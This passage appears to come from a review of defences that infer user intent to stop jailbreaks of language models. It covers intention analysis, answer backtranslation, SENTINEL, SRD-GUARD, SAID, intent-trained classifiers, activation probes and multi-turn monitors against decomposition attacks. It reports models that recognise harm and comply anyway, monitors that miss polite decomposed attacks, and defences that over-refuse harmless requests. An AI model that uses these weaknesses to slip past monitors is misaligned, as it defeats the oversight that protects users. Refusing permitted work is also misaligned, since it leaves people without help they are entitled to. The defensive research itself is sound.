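| Reply shows no recognition | Blind refusal | Deflection |

An ordinary test counts a blind refusal as a success, even though the model hasn't shown that it identified what was wrong with the request. Intention Analysis probably produced many such refusals when its intentions were scrambled.

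Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how often models recognized the user's intention, and report rates near 100% for several models. They counted recognition as successful if the first reply opened with the phrase the prompt had asked for. They say that replies with this opening also identified the intention correctly, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. Given a scenario about forcing residents out of their homes by any means, ChatGLM-6B produced the required phrase, described a plan to redevelop the area while keeping the residents safe, and went on to refuse. This counts as successful recognition under the paper's rule, although on any ordinary reading the model refused without recognizing the harmful intent.

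Even so, the same experiment provides good evidence of the second failure. Among the models with recognition rates near 100%, the share of harmful final answers ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B-Chat. Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences to how safe each model was to begin with.

Yeo and colleagues give examples of Intention Analysis failing in two ways. In one example, Qwen accepted a request's stated literary purpose and complied. In another, a Llama model that had undergone harmful fine-tuning described the request as harmful and then complied.

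The researchers also took PAIR attacks that had beaten undefended models and gave them to the same models again, this time with intent statements written by Intent-FT models. GPT-4.1-mini resisted almost every attack, and Llama resisted many more than before. Qwen improved only a little. It often answered even when given a correct reading of the user's intent, which the researchers attributed to its weaker safety training. This may also help explain why Intention Analysis did so badly on Qwen, although the researchers stress that models differ in their ability to infer harmful intent.

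The second failure is common in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of these models were almost always right when asked whether a request was harmful, yet answered harmful requests at high rates. They still gave a substantial share of harmful answers when prompted in the manner of Intention Analysis. One model called a request unethical and illegal, then carried it out on the grounds that the user had asked. Scoring with Zhang and colleagues' list of phrases would have counted that reply as a refusal.

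In and colleagues trace this to training on mathematics and code, which teaches a model to understand a problem and then solve it. They retrained the models on 1,000 examples with a harm assessment between those two steps. If the assessment finds harm, the reasoning stops. On an eight-billion-parameter model, average attack success over six test sets fell from 83.5% to 4.8%, though 21.2% of the disguised WildJailbreak prompts still worked. When the researchers removed the assessment from the training examples but kept the instruction to stop, average success was 15.6%. Most of the gain came from teaching the model to stop, and a smaller part from having it assess the harm first.

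Unlike Intent-FT, this design has the model state a verdict, and wrong verdicts lead it to refuse harmless requests. The same model's refusals on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 14.0%, and a seven-billion-parameter model's rose from zero to 31.6%. The balance of harmful and harmless training examples had a large effect. With no harmless examples among the 1,000, the smaller model refused 84.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. With 500 harmless examples, it refused 2% but answered 73.4% of attacks. Tripling the training set reduced refusals to 2.4% on both models without making them easier to attack.

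A model's stated intent may not match its answer, which makes logged intent statements less reliable for diagnosing failures. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) judged the reasoning and the final answer separately in five reasoning models. On one set of harmful requests, one was safe and the other unsafe in 0% to 26.2% of cases, depending on the model. In most of these mismatches the reasoning was unsafe and the answer safe, so a worrying statement in a log does not always mean that harm followed. The measure also counts reasoning as unsafe when the model recognizes the harm but continues anyway, so it cannot distinguish misreading a request from failing to act on a correct reading.

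*SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary how much computation they use for each token, used a probe to read harmful intent from a model's internal states instead of its written output. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a danger signal appeared by the twentieth layer, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

The two failures need different fixes. A model that misreads requests needs more training on disguised ones, or a separate model that is better at identifying intent. If a model identifies harmful intent but answers anyway, making it better at identifying intent will achieve little, and the developer has to make the response depend on the intent identified. That can mean training of the kind In and colleagues used, or taking the decision away from the answering model. A different model can also identify the intent. When Zhang and colleagues had Vicuna-7B state the intentions for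 the larger Vicuna-13B, attack success on DAN was 1.25%, compared with 0.64% when the larger model stated them itself and 54.7% with no intention analysis.

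## Inferring intent with a separate component

An answering model can recognise a harmful purpose and still carry out the request, so several designs check for harmful intent in a separate step that does not also have to be helpful. That step may use another model, a small classifier, or a new call to the same model that omits the original request. The designs differ mainly in what this step reads: a draft of the answer, a plainer version of the request, the request as written, or the answering model's internal states.

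### Working back from the answer

An attacker writes every word of a request but controls the reply only indirectly. For an attack to succeed, the reply has to contain what the attacker wanted, and it usually does so fairly plainly because the answering model has already worked out what the request asked for. For example, a long role-play prompt may produce a page of chemistry, which shows that the request was for chemistry. A filter that reads a draft of the reply can therefore see how the model interpreted the request, instead of having to predict this from the request alone. Output classifiers in production systems use the same evidence, usually without reconstructing a request from it. However, a draft doesn't show what the user intends to do with the information.

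Yihan Wang and colleagues proposed the simplest version, backtranslation, in 2024. The target model drafts an answer, and a language model given only that draft infers a request that could have produced it. The inferred request tends to be plainly worded because the draft gives little basis for reconstructing any disguise in the original. If the target model refuses the inferred request, the system refuses the original. Even when a request is harmless, the user has to wait for the draft, the inferred request and the target model's second reply. The method assumes that the draft reveals the harm and that the target model would refuse the same request in plain words.

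SENTINEL, the defence in *Reactivating Alignment*, interrupts the model after every ten tokens of its answer, up to ten times, and looks for the part of the request that the answer so far is responding to. Each check has four steps.

1. It cuts the request and the partial answer into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens, and represents each window by the average of the model's final-layer internal states.
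2. It gives every window a weight, so that request windows and answer windows with similar meanings score highly.
3. It turns those weights into a score for each token and drops low-scoring tokens at five different cut-offs. Of the resulting fragments, it keeps two that differ from each other.
4. It runs both fragments through the model and measures how closely the internal state resembles the states that harmful requests produce. If the average is too high, it stops the answer and adds a refusal.

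In the second step, SENTINEL chooses weights p for the request windows and q for the answer windows, each summing to 1, to minimise pᵀAq − α(pᵀBp + qᵀCq), with α set to 0.25. A holds the squared distances between request windows and answer windows, B those among request windows, and C those among answer windows. The first term is the average distance between a request window and an answer window drawn with these weights. Minimising it alone would put all the weight on the closest pair. The second term rewards spreading the weight over windows with different meanings, which keeps enough context to understand the request.

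For the last step, the researchers average the model's internal states over harmful prompts and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction, and a fragment's score is how far its state lies along that direction. They set the threshold two standard deviations above the mean score for harmless text, which should stop about 2.5% of ordinary requests.

The tests covered seven attacks on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 300 cases per attack from the public benchmark HarmBench. SENTINEL cut the PAIR attack's success rate from 67% to 2% on Mistral-7B and from 67.3% to 7.3% on Vicuna-7B. The 7.3% was the highest success rate of any attack on any model with SENTINEL in place. SENTINEL wrongly blocked between 1.6% and 3.1% of ordinary requests.

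SENTINEL's results are worse on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It refused between 21% and 34% of them, and on Mistral the rate rose from under 2% to almost 25%. The paper describes this over-refusal as low, which is fair relative to the alternatives it tested, since SENTINEL refused fewer of these requests in eight of nine comparisons. An operator whose users often ask about sensitive subjects would still refuse many harmless requests.

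*Reactivating Alignment* also compares SENTINEL with Intention Analysis on two further models. The two-prompt version of Intention Analysis did slightly better than SENTINEL against machine-optimised strings. It did worse against two attacks that break the assumption that a model will follow the defender's instructions over those inside the request. Those attacks succeeded between 8.7% and 13% of the time against Intention Analysis and at most 0.7% of the time against SENTINEL. This difference is to be expected, because Intention Analysis prompts a model to analyse text that may contain orders to do something else, whereas SENTINEL's matching step is arithmetic on internal states and contains no instruction to override.

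But the matching depends on the answer being about the request. To test the matching, the researchers measured how often tokens from the original harmful request outscored the tokens around them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores approached 1 for two attacks. For a third, which surrounds the request with an elaborate role, the score was about 0.9 on Llama 2 but only 0.75 on Vicuna, because Vicuna tended to play the role and neglect the request. SENTINEL still caught most of those attacks, apparently because the role itself was harmful, an advantage it would lose if the role were harmless.

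On one A100 graphics processor, extraction and scoring took about 0.17 seconds on average for the shortest attack prompts and 0.43 for the longest. If these are times per check, the system may spend less time on attacks, which it often stops early, than on harmless answers, which go through all ten checks. The paper's estimate of under 10% extra time is theoretical. Ten checks at ten-token intervals cover only the first 100 tokens, so the design relies on a harmful purpose showing by then.

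### Restating the request before judging it

A defence can restate the request plainly and judge the restatement, without waiting for an answer. This resembles Intention Analysis, except that the component that judges the restatement never sees the disguised request.

In SRD-GUARD, the defence by Wang and Wan, a reasoning model writes five plain versions of the request. The model must not add new aims or soften harmful ones. Four small open models then score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10. The system averages the four scores for each text and blocks the request if any average is 6 or more. If all six averages are below 3, the original goes through unchanged.

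In the cases in between, what the answering model receives depends on whether rewriting raised the average risk. If it did not, the model receives the original with a safety warning. If it did, the story may have been hiding a harmful request, and the model receives the riskiest rewrite with a warning. Wang and Wan found that a model is more likely to refuse a harmful request when the harm is explicit, so sending the riskiest rewrite can work, but only if the answering model still refuses explicit requests.

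The tests of SRD-GUARD used 300 harmful prompts under three attacks. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has its own safety training, the attacks succeeded between 15% and 53% of the time without a defence and never with SRD-GUARD. On a version of Llama 3 stripped of most of its safety behaviour, they still succeeded 9%, 15% and 1.7% of the time with SRD-GUARD. Refusals of 300 harmless but sensitive requests from OR-Bench's hard subset rose by about two points on each model, to 12% and 8%. With Intention Analysis, the models refused 38% and 46% of the same requests.

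Much of the protection came from rewriting. When the researchers removed it and kept the scorers, average attack success rose from 8.6% to 49.3% on Llama and from zero to 35.5% on DeepSeek. Without rewriting, a scorer sees only the disguised request, which apparently fools it in much the same way as it fools the answering model.

Some other results are hard to reconcile with the design. One high-scoring rewrite is enough to block a request, so extra rewrites should block more harmless requests. Yet wrongful refusals on Llama fell from 24% with one rewrite to 8% with five, then rose to 12% with seven. Adding a fifth scorer raised wrongful refusals from 8% to 32% and let through more than twice as many attacks. Either the results vary considerably between runs or they depend on details of the setup that the averages don't show. If Wang and Wan chose five rewrites and four scorers using the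 same prompts they report results on, 8% is closer to a best case than to the rate an operator should expect.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Each request needs five rewrites and 24 scores, and the models that produce them have to stay loaded alongside the one answering. Wang and Wan acknowledge the hardware requirements but give no timings.

*SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a lighter design that uses only the model that answers the user. In the first call, the model summarises the user's core goal in a sentence, with instructions to ignore stories and formatting. The instructions don't mention harm, so that the model doesn't treat every user as a suspect. If the input is longer than 500 tokens, the system first splits it, and the model summarises each part separately. In a second call, the model receives each summary after a short opening phrase called a safety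 prefix, and the system checks whether the reply contains a refusal. If the model refuses any summary, the system rejects the whole request. Otherwise the model answers the original request.

The researchers choose a prefix for each model in advance from 50 candidates. They pick the one that makes the model refuse the largest number of harmful prompts while still responding usefully to a minimum share of harmless ones. Short neutral phrases worked well. On one model, "Can I" did better than politer and longer openings, which may have diluted the harmful request.

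A judge scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the scores were averaged over six attacks. The average fell from 4.34 to 1.05 on Vicuna-7B, from 3.05 to 1.03 on Vicuna-13B and from 4.16 to 1.27 on Guanaco-13B. Llama 2 started at 1.55 and had little room to improve. All these models are from 2023, and the attacks were static.

Intention Analysis matched SAID's harm scores on three of the four models but lowered the quality of harmless answers more. On Llama 2, their average quality rating out of 5 was 4.06 without a defence, 4.00 with SAID and 2.41 with Intention Analysis. SAID took between 1.04 and 1.34 times as long per token as the undefended model, and Intention Analysis took about twice as long. But a per-token average does not show how long a user waits for the first word, and every request needs at least a summary and a probe before the answer can begin.

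Rejecting the whole input after one refusal is more likely to block harmless inputs when they are long. If the model wrongly refused 2% of harmless summaries and the errors were independent, a harmless document split into ten parts would have an 18% chance of rejection (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Splitting still seems worthwhile, because it lowered the harm scores for DeepInception, an attack that spreads its purpose across a long nested story. Even with splitting, SAID's worst result was against DeepInception, with a harm score of 1.94 on Guanaco.

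Both designs assume that the story around a request can be removed without changing what the user wants. Wang and Wan point out that a research purpose or a safety claim may be a disguise or a real part of the request, and that no clear linguistic boundary separates the two. For example, a nurse might ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous because a patient has taken too many tablets. Reducing the question to its core goal may leave only a request for a toxic dose. SRD-GUARD tells its rewriter to keep context that matters, while SAID tells the model to ignore background stories, so SAID seems more likely to make this mistake.

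SAID also relies on the answering model's judgement, so a model that would answer the plain request will not refuse the summary either. SRD-GUARD avoids this problem by using scorers outside the answering model, but they require much more computation.

### Classifiers trained with intent labels

Most safety classifiers learn to go straight from a request to a verdict. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to write down the user's intent before giving a verdict. Intent-FT has a similar format, but its model then answers the user, whereas these classifiers only label the request.

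They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of a public collection of safety prompts. From the rest, they kept the hard requests, those to which the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Six students divided up these requests. For each one, a student wrote a sentence on what the user wanted and judged how harmful the request was. This produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 requests. The students' verdicts differed from the collection's original labels on more than a quarter of the requests. On the 225 requests that more than one student labelled, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

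The researchers measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. In the most direct comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same requests in two ways. The version trained to write the intent before the verdict scored 0.750, compared with 0.668 for the version trained to give only the verdict. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 0.687 when prompted to reason step by step, so extra writing before the verdict does not explain the whole gain. Both fine-tuned versions' scores come from the validation sets that the researchers also used to choose each version's learning rate, not from their five final benchmarks.

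Intent labels added much less when the classifier already learned from written reasoning. The researchers trained a smaller model on explanations written by a larger one and varied only the annotations. Average F1 was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' verdicts, and 0.822 when their intent sentences were added, so better verdicts and stated intents contributed about equally. The gain may be small because an explanation of why a request is harmful will often mention its purpose anyway.

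Ferrao and colleagues also report that training with intent beat training without it in 9 of 12 pairings of larger and smaller models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because each pairing had two versions with intent, one written by people and one by a model, and only one without. If all three were equally good, one of the two intent versions would do best in about 8 of 12 pairings by chance.

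The paper's best classifier, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 0.836 when the reward depended on the accuracy of the stated intent as well as the verdict, and 0.818 when it depended only on the verdict and the output format. The best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5.4, scored 0.815. Both versions of the classifier stated an intent, so comparing them tests whether rewarding accurate intents helps, not whether stating an intent helps. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of test examples but not for variation between training runs. With another training method in the same paper, results over ten sets of training data had a standard deviation of 0.010, so the 0.018 gap between the two versions could shrink if someone repeated the training.

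The fine-tuned classifier took about 5 milliseconds per request and the reinforced one about 25. For an operator handling a lot of traffic, this speed is a large advantage over designs that call several language models.

Their mistakes resemble the two failures found in answering models. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark with many disguised requests, 69% of the fine-tuned classifier's errors were harmful requests that it labelled safe, often after stating the cover story as the user's intent. On real conversations with chatbots, it also refused harmless requests because they contained alarming words. In a few of these, the fine-tuned and reinforced classifiers stated nearly the same intent but gave opposite verdicts.

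The human labels also limit the classifier. Under the guidelines, the students had to infer intent from the request alone and not speculate about motives the text did not support. This was sensible, since they had no other information, but it means the classifier can learn only the purpose a careful reader would infer.

### Probes on the model's internal states

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the answering model's internal states while the model processes a request. Each layer of the model produces a new state, a set of numbers, for every token. If harmful purpose leaves a recognisable trace in those states, a probe can detect it before the model starts to answer.

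Rahman (2026), in *Truth lies deep*, makes the boldest claim about where that trace lies, placing it in the early layers. In tests on three families of small models, Phi-3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma, requests wrapped harm in a harmless story. The early layers kept a distinct sign of harm, but it collapsed about 15% to 20% of the way through the stack as the model incorporated the story, and detection from late layers fell below 20%. Rahman reports that a probe on the early layers beat standard guardrails by 20% to 50% on one public dataset. Because this is a five-page conference paper, and Rahman calls the collapse universal after finding it in three families of small models, the claim is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a basis for deployment.

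Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, studied seven open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They trained a small probe on every layer, using the internal state at the last token of the request, then combined a few layers that carried different information. Their detector, also called Sentinel but unrelated to SENTINEL, has under five million parameters and adds about 50 milliseconds because it reuses states the model already computes. Probes on individual layers separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy, and the combined detector stayed above 94% under attack. It missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did.

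In both papers the signal weakens in later layers, but the papers differ on where it is clearest. Liu and colleagues find it clearest in the intermediate layers. Earlier research they cite found that the lowest layers mostly carry wording, and that meaning and context come together further up. An early layer may therefore still show a harm signal for a disguised request only because some of the harmful vocabulary remains. In that case, Rahman's probe would be a surface-form defence even though it reads internal states, and it would miss an attack that avoided the vocabulary. Testing it on harmless requests with alarming words would help to tell, since a probe that reads vocabulary would flag those as well.

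A similar doubt applies to probes on the intermediate layers. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on harmful questions about prohibited topics and on ordinary safe instructions. One pair they show contrasts a question about making illegal drugs with one about grilling salmon. A probe can tell these apart by topic without representing the user's intent. The matched prompts in OpenSafeIntent, which differ only in intent, would be a harder test. Liu and colleagues call the signals "correlated with harmful prompting" and do not claim that they affect the model's output.

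SENTINEL provides some indirect evidence because it also relies on a kind of probe. When its developers applied the refusal direction to a whole disguised conversation, the scores of attacks and harmless requests often overlapped. The scores separated after they extracted the part that matched the answer. So at the layer they used, the disguise weakened the signal, and removing the disguise restored it. This is consistent with a signal that fades, but they had picked that layer for its performance on undisguised prompts, and another layer might have done better.

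Probes take little compute, but they require access to the model's internal activations, so a company that rents a model through a text interface cannot use them. Each probe is also specific to one model, so an operator should expect to retrain and retest it whenever the model changes.

### What each design depends on

The harm scores, F1 values and success rates above cannot be used to rank the four families because they come from different models, attacks and judges, but the families' assumptions are easier to compare.

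| Family | What it reads | What it assumes | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the answer (backtranslation, SENTINEL) | A draft or partial answer; SENTINEL also reads the request and internal states | The answer shows the harmful purpose, and shows it early enough | The answer is harmless on its face, drifts away from the request, or turns harmful after the checks end |
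| Rewriting and probing the request (SRD-GUARD, SAID) | Plain restatements of the request; SRD-GUARD also scores the original | The story can be removed without losing the goal, and some model will object to what remains | The restatement keeps the cover story or drops genuine context, or the request never contained the goal |
| Classifiers trained with intent labels | The request as written | A careful reader could infer the purpose from the text, and the verdict follows from the stated intent | The stated intent repeats the cover story, or the verdict reacts to alarming words |
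| Activation probes | The answering model's internal states | Harmful purpose leaves a trace distinct from topic and vocabulary, at a depth the probe covers | The probe has learned topic or vocabulary, the disguise erases the trace, or the model has changed since training |

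## Inferring intent across turns and conversations

A safeguard that reads only one request can identify its purpose only if the request reveals it. The question about whittling a knife did not, and neither does an example from Yuan and colleagues, which asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. If the person asking had written ten messages earlier that they wanted to hurt a neighbour, that would change what the question probably means, but a safeguard could take this into account only if it could still read the earlier message.

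In this example the purpose appears somewhere in the conversation, but it may not appear at all when an attacker uses decomposition. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines decomposition as a sequence of sub-requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although no single one does. Because each request is harmless when read alone, a safeguard against decomposition needs some form of memory, and designers have to decide what that memory should hold.

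### Checking the request, then the reply

*Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs' Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called BIID that infers intent twice in each turn. Before the model answers, a forward check describes the intention behind the user's latest request and determines whether to refuse it. If the request passes, the answering model drafts a reply. A backward check then infers the user's purpose from the draft, much as backtranslation does, and again determines whether to refuse.

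"Bidirectional" refers to the request and the reply, not to earlier and later turns. In the paper's equations, the forward check receives only the current request, and the backward check receives only the reply. The conversation history still affects the backward check indirectly, because the answering model uses the whole conversation to write its reply. If a user's fourth message is "and the second one?", the forward check has almost no information about what the user wants, but the reply will usually make clear what "the second one" was. A harmful goal split into smaller requests would pass both checks if the reply to the last request looked harmless. Tong and colleagues describe the method as following intent as the conversation develops, so their code may give the forward check more context than the equations show.

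The tests of BIID used three collections of multi-turn conversations, including 144 from MHJ, a set of jailbreaks written by people. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without a defence, then with BIID. The figure in brackets is the lowest rate among seven other defences.

| Collection | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | 57.9 → 1.4 (14.1) | 53.4 → 0.7 (19.4) | 42.7 → 0.0 (7.9) |
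| SafeDialBench | 15.6 → 1.9 (2.6) | 3.2 → 0.0 (0.0) | 14.7 → 1.2 (0.0) |
| CoSafe | 4.7 → 0.5 (1.0) | 2.0 → 0.5 (0.0) | 5.8 → 0.0 (0.0) |

The MHJ row is the most informative because, on the other two collections, the undefended models already resisted most attacks and several defences' results differed by only one or two conversations. BIID also limited two automated multi-turn attacks on the Llama models to success rates of at most 2%, compared with up to 49.5% without a defence.

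Tong and colleagues also recorded which check caught each attack. The forward check stopped most plain harmful requests, machine-optimised strings and attempts with one of the two automated multi-turn attacks. Role-play templates often got past it, but the backward check caught them. Many attempts with the other multi-turn attack passed both checks and still drew a harmless reply, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the requests having been softened too much. That attack's low success rate is therefore only partly evidence that BIID's checks work.

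None of the attacks was designed to defeat BIID, and at least one may have been weak. In this test, PAIR succeeded on 18% of JailbreakBench requests against undefended Llama-3.1-8B. In Yeo and colleagues' test of the same model and benchmark, it succeeded on 88%, even though they counted only the most harmful answers as successes. If Tong and colleagues ran the multi-turn attacks with similarly little effort, BIID faced an easier test than the table suggests.

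They also report no false-positive rate. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, whose requests are mostly ordinary, and found that BIID kept quality high relative to the protection it gave. BIID has two chances to refuse in every turn, so an operator would still need to know how often it interrupts long, harmless conversations about sensitive subjects. Small error rates add up over many turns, as they do over the parts of a long document in SAID.

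### Re-scoring the conversation after every turn

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed sequential monitors to catch decomposition. After each turn, a separate model rereads the conversation and estimates the probability that the user has a harmful aim. The system halts the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. The researchers tested the monitor on DecomposedHarm, a benchmark they built from harmful tasks rewritten as sequences of innocent-looking requests, and reported a defence success rate of 93%.

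Pratap and colleagues included a monitor of this type in their audit. The original design did not specify how to add up evidence from successive turns, so they chose a rule themselves, a running sum known as CUSUM:

G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + l_i), with G_0 = 0.

Here l_i is the evidence of harm from turn i, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between how common the turn's score is among harmful turns and how common it is among harmless ones. A score twice as common among harmful turns adds 0.69 to G, and a score half as common subtracts 0.69. The monitor halts the conversation when G reaches a threshold h. G can never fall below zero, so a long harmless opening cannot offset evidence of a later attack.

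The invented figures below show two attacks of four turns each, with h set at 3.

| Turn | First attack: l | First attack: G | Second attack: l | Second attack: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first attack triggers an alarm at turn 4, although no single turn would have reached the threshold. The second stays far below the threshold because each turn looks about as suspicious as ordinary conversation.

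For a given limit on false alarms, CUSUM is mathematically guaranteed to detect a change about as fast as any rule can in the worst case. The guarantee requires l to be negative on average in harmless conversations and positive on average once an attack begins. Pratap and colleagues predicted that decomposition would violate the second condition, so the rule would have nothing to add up.

Their results fit the prediction. Attacks succeeded in 2,526 of 6,000 conversations, and the monitor flagged 306 of those, a recall of 12.11%. It also flagged 523 of the remaining 3,474 conversations, which they report as a false-positive rate of 15.1%. On these figures, the monitor was slightly more likely to flag a conversation when no harm occurred than when an attack succeeded.

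But the 15.1% probably isn't a false-positive rate in the usual sense, because all 6,000 conversations appear to have been attacks. The 3,474 "clean" ones would then be attacks that failed. An alarm during a failed attack is not a mistake, and some of these attacks may have failed because the alarm halted them. If that were true of all 523 that set off the alarm, the monitor would have caught 829 of the 3,049 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, or 27%, which is still poor. If every conversation was an attack, operators also can't use the audit to estimate how many harmless users the monitor would interrupt.

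The alarm rates also varied between models, from 0.6% of conversations with OLMo to 26.8% with Gemma. A monitor that read only the users' messages should have flagged the same attacks at about the same rate whichever model received them. Either the monitor also read the models' replies, or the conversations differed. In both cases, the pooled recall depends partly on which six models the researchers tested.

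### Why 93% and 12% can both be right

Pratap and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the polite role-play turns in their own collection, which they say look less suspicious than individual steps in DecomposedHarm. Pramod and colleagues provide some independent support. They expanded DecomposedHarm's tasks into full conversations between a user and an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message flagged 78.4% of the harmful conversations while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones, so most of these attacks contained at least one step that looked bad by itself. However, the agent's message can reveal more than the user's request because it often includes reasoning about the task.

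The choice of stopping rule matters at least as much. In decomposition, the evidence lies in how the requests combine, and a monitor that rereads the whole conversation can notice that the first and fourth requests are dangerous together. The audit's formula instead adds up scores from a "turn-level scorer". Pratap and colleagues call CUSUM the most favourable statistic available, and it is the best way to add up separate pieces of evidence, but if each score reflects one turn alone, no method of adding can recover how the turns fit together. The audit's configuration also mentions applying the monitor to the cumulative conversation, so it is unclear how much each score took into account.

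Tracking suspicion over time can still help. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a covert task over several code changes. Monitors that were just given more history missed the task, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it.

Another difference is that half of the audit's records came from a keyword scorer and half from a language-model scorer. The keyword scorer is a surface-form defence, so it would probably miss attacks in polite language. Pratap and colleagues pooled the two and say that reporting them separately is the most important follow-up. Even if the keyword scorer caught nothing and each half contained the same number of successful attacks, the language-model scorer's recall would be only about 24%. Pooling therefore explains at most a small part of the gap.

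The original result does seem to hold for the kind of attack it was first tested on. When Pramod and colleagues re-tested a sequential monitor that read everything up to the current message, it flagged 95.6% of the harmful conversations, with false positives again held to 10%. They used fixed attacks, and one model, Gemma, wrote all the agents' messages and tool results. They say good performance on their benchmark shows nothing about how a monitor would perform against an intentional adversary.

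They also compared the timing of alarms in each harmful conversation with a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. The sequential monitor's first alarm fell inside this window in only 16.6% of harmful conversations. Most of the others came too early, often at the user's message just before the window opened. In a sample of 21 early alarms, many were reactions to preparatory steps, and one came before anything harmful had appeared.

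An early alarm on a real attack is hardly a failure if the goal is to prevent harm. But such a monitor may also stop harmless users, since they take preparatory steps too. A 10% false-positive rate may be tolerable when an alarm sends the conversation to a slower, better check, but it would be far too high for a public chatbot that halts the conversation at every alarm.

Telling the monitor to judge the agent's latest action, with the same history in view, raised the share of alarms inside the window to 43.3% and barely changed recall. This version also handled malicious instructions planted in tool results, where the original did no better than chance. However, the change makes the monitor less useful for inferring intent. An agent that refuses a request has done nothing harmful, but the request is still evidence of what the user wants, and an operator may need that evidence when the next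 request arrives.

### Notes that carry over to the next conversation

Both designs lose their memory when the user opens a new chat. OpenAI has deployed a safeguard that retains some context between chats. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes them from the memory that personalises ChatGPT's answers. It says it keeps them for "a limited time" but doesn't specify how long.

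The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. If a user shows signs in one conversation that they may want to hurt someone, and in a later one asks a question that would look harmless on its own, the note lets the model take those signs into account. It can then withhold details, try to calm the situation or direct the user towards help. A note preserves what the user said, unlike a running sum, so the model can judge whether the earlier remark is relevant to the new request.

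El Observador's *OpenAI admite que revisa conversaciones en ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's 2025 admission that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and the non-profit Common Sense Media found the same pattern in four leading chatbots that year, according to Futurism's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. OpenAI therefore changed its policies and training so that ChatGPT would give more weight to warning signs from earlier in the same chat.

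The table shows the improvements OpenAI reports in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. The figures for separate conversations come from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

| Type of risk | Within one long conversation | Across conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI ran these tests internally, on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and published no baselines. If the percentages are relative, a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% safe responses, which leaves 70% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% unsafe. Without the baselines, outsiders also can't compare the two columns, because a smaller improvement may mean that the model was already doing well.

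OpenAI also rated the notes themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. The factuality score matters more here because a false note about violent intentions could affect how ChatGPT treats a person in later chats. The average doesn't show how many notes were seriously wrong. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the notes. OpenAI did not publish how often the notes made ChatGPT too cautious with someone writing a crime novel or worrying about a friend.

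OpenAI says only that it "may explore" similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, and none of the titles in its *Safety* news listing from 7 October to 9 November 2026 refers to such an extension. A company that wants to detect a decomposed cyberattack therefore can't treat this feature as evidence that the approach works. The problems also differ, because a person in crisis often says something alarming that a note can record, while someone who decomposes a technical task may never say anything worth noting.

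### Later changes and outside tests

At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause an account after several such chats. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* also reports that ChatGPT will restrict practical information on weapons and security systems for teenagers, even when nothing suggests a violent purpose. This restriction relies less on inferring intent. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, which may provide more evidence.

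No outside researchers appear to have tested the safety summaries directly. The closest test is Common Sense Media's October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, which examined related safeguards. Its researchers wrote 390 mental-health prompts, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of these before the teen version launched and 23% afterwards. These were failures to respond to the current prompt, and better memory would not necessarily fix them.

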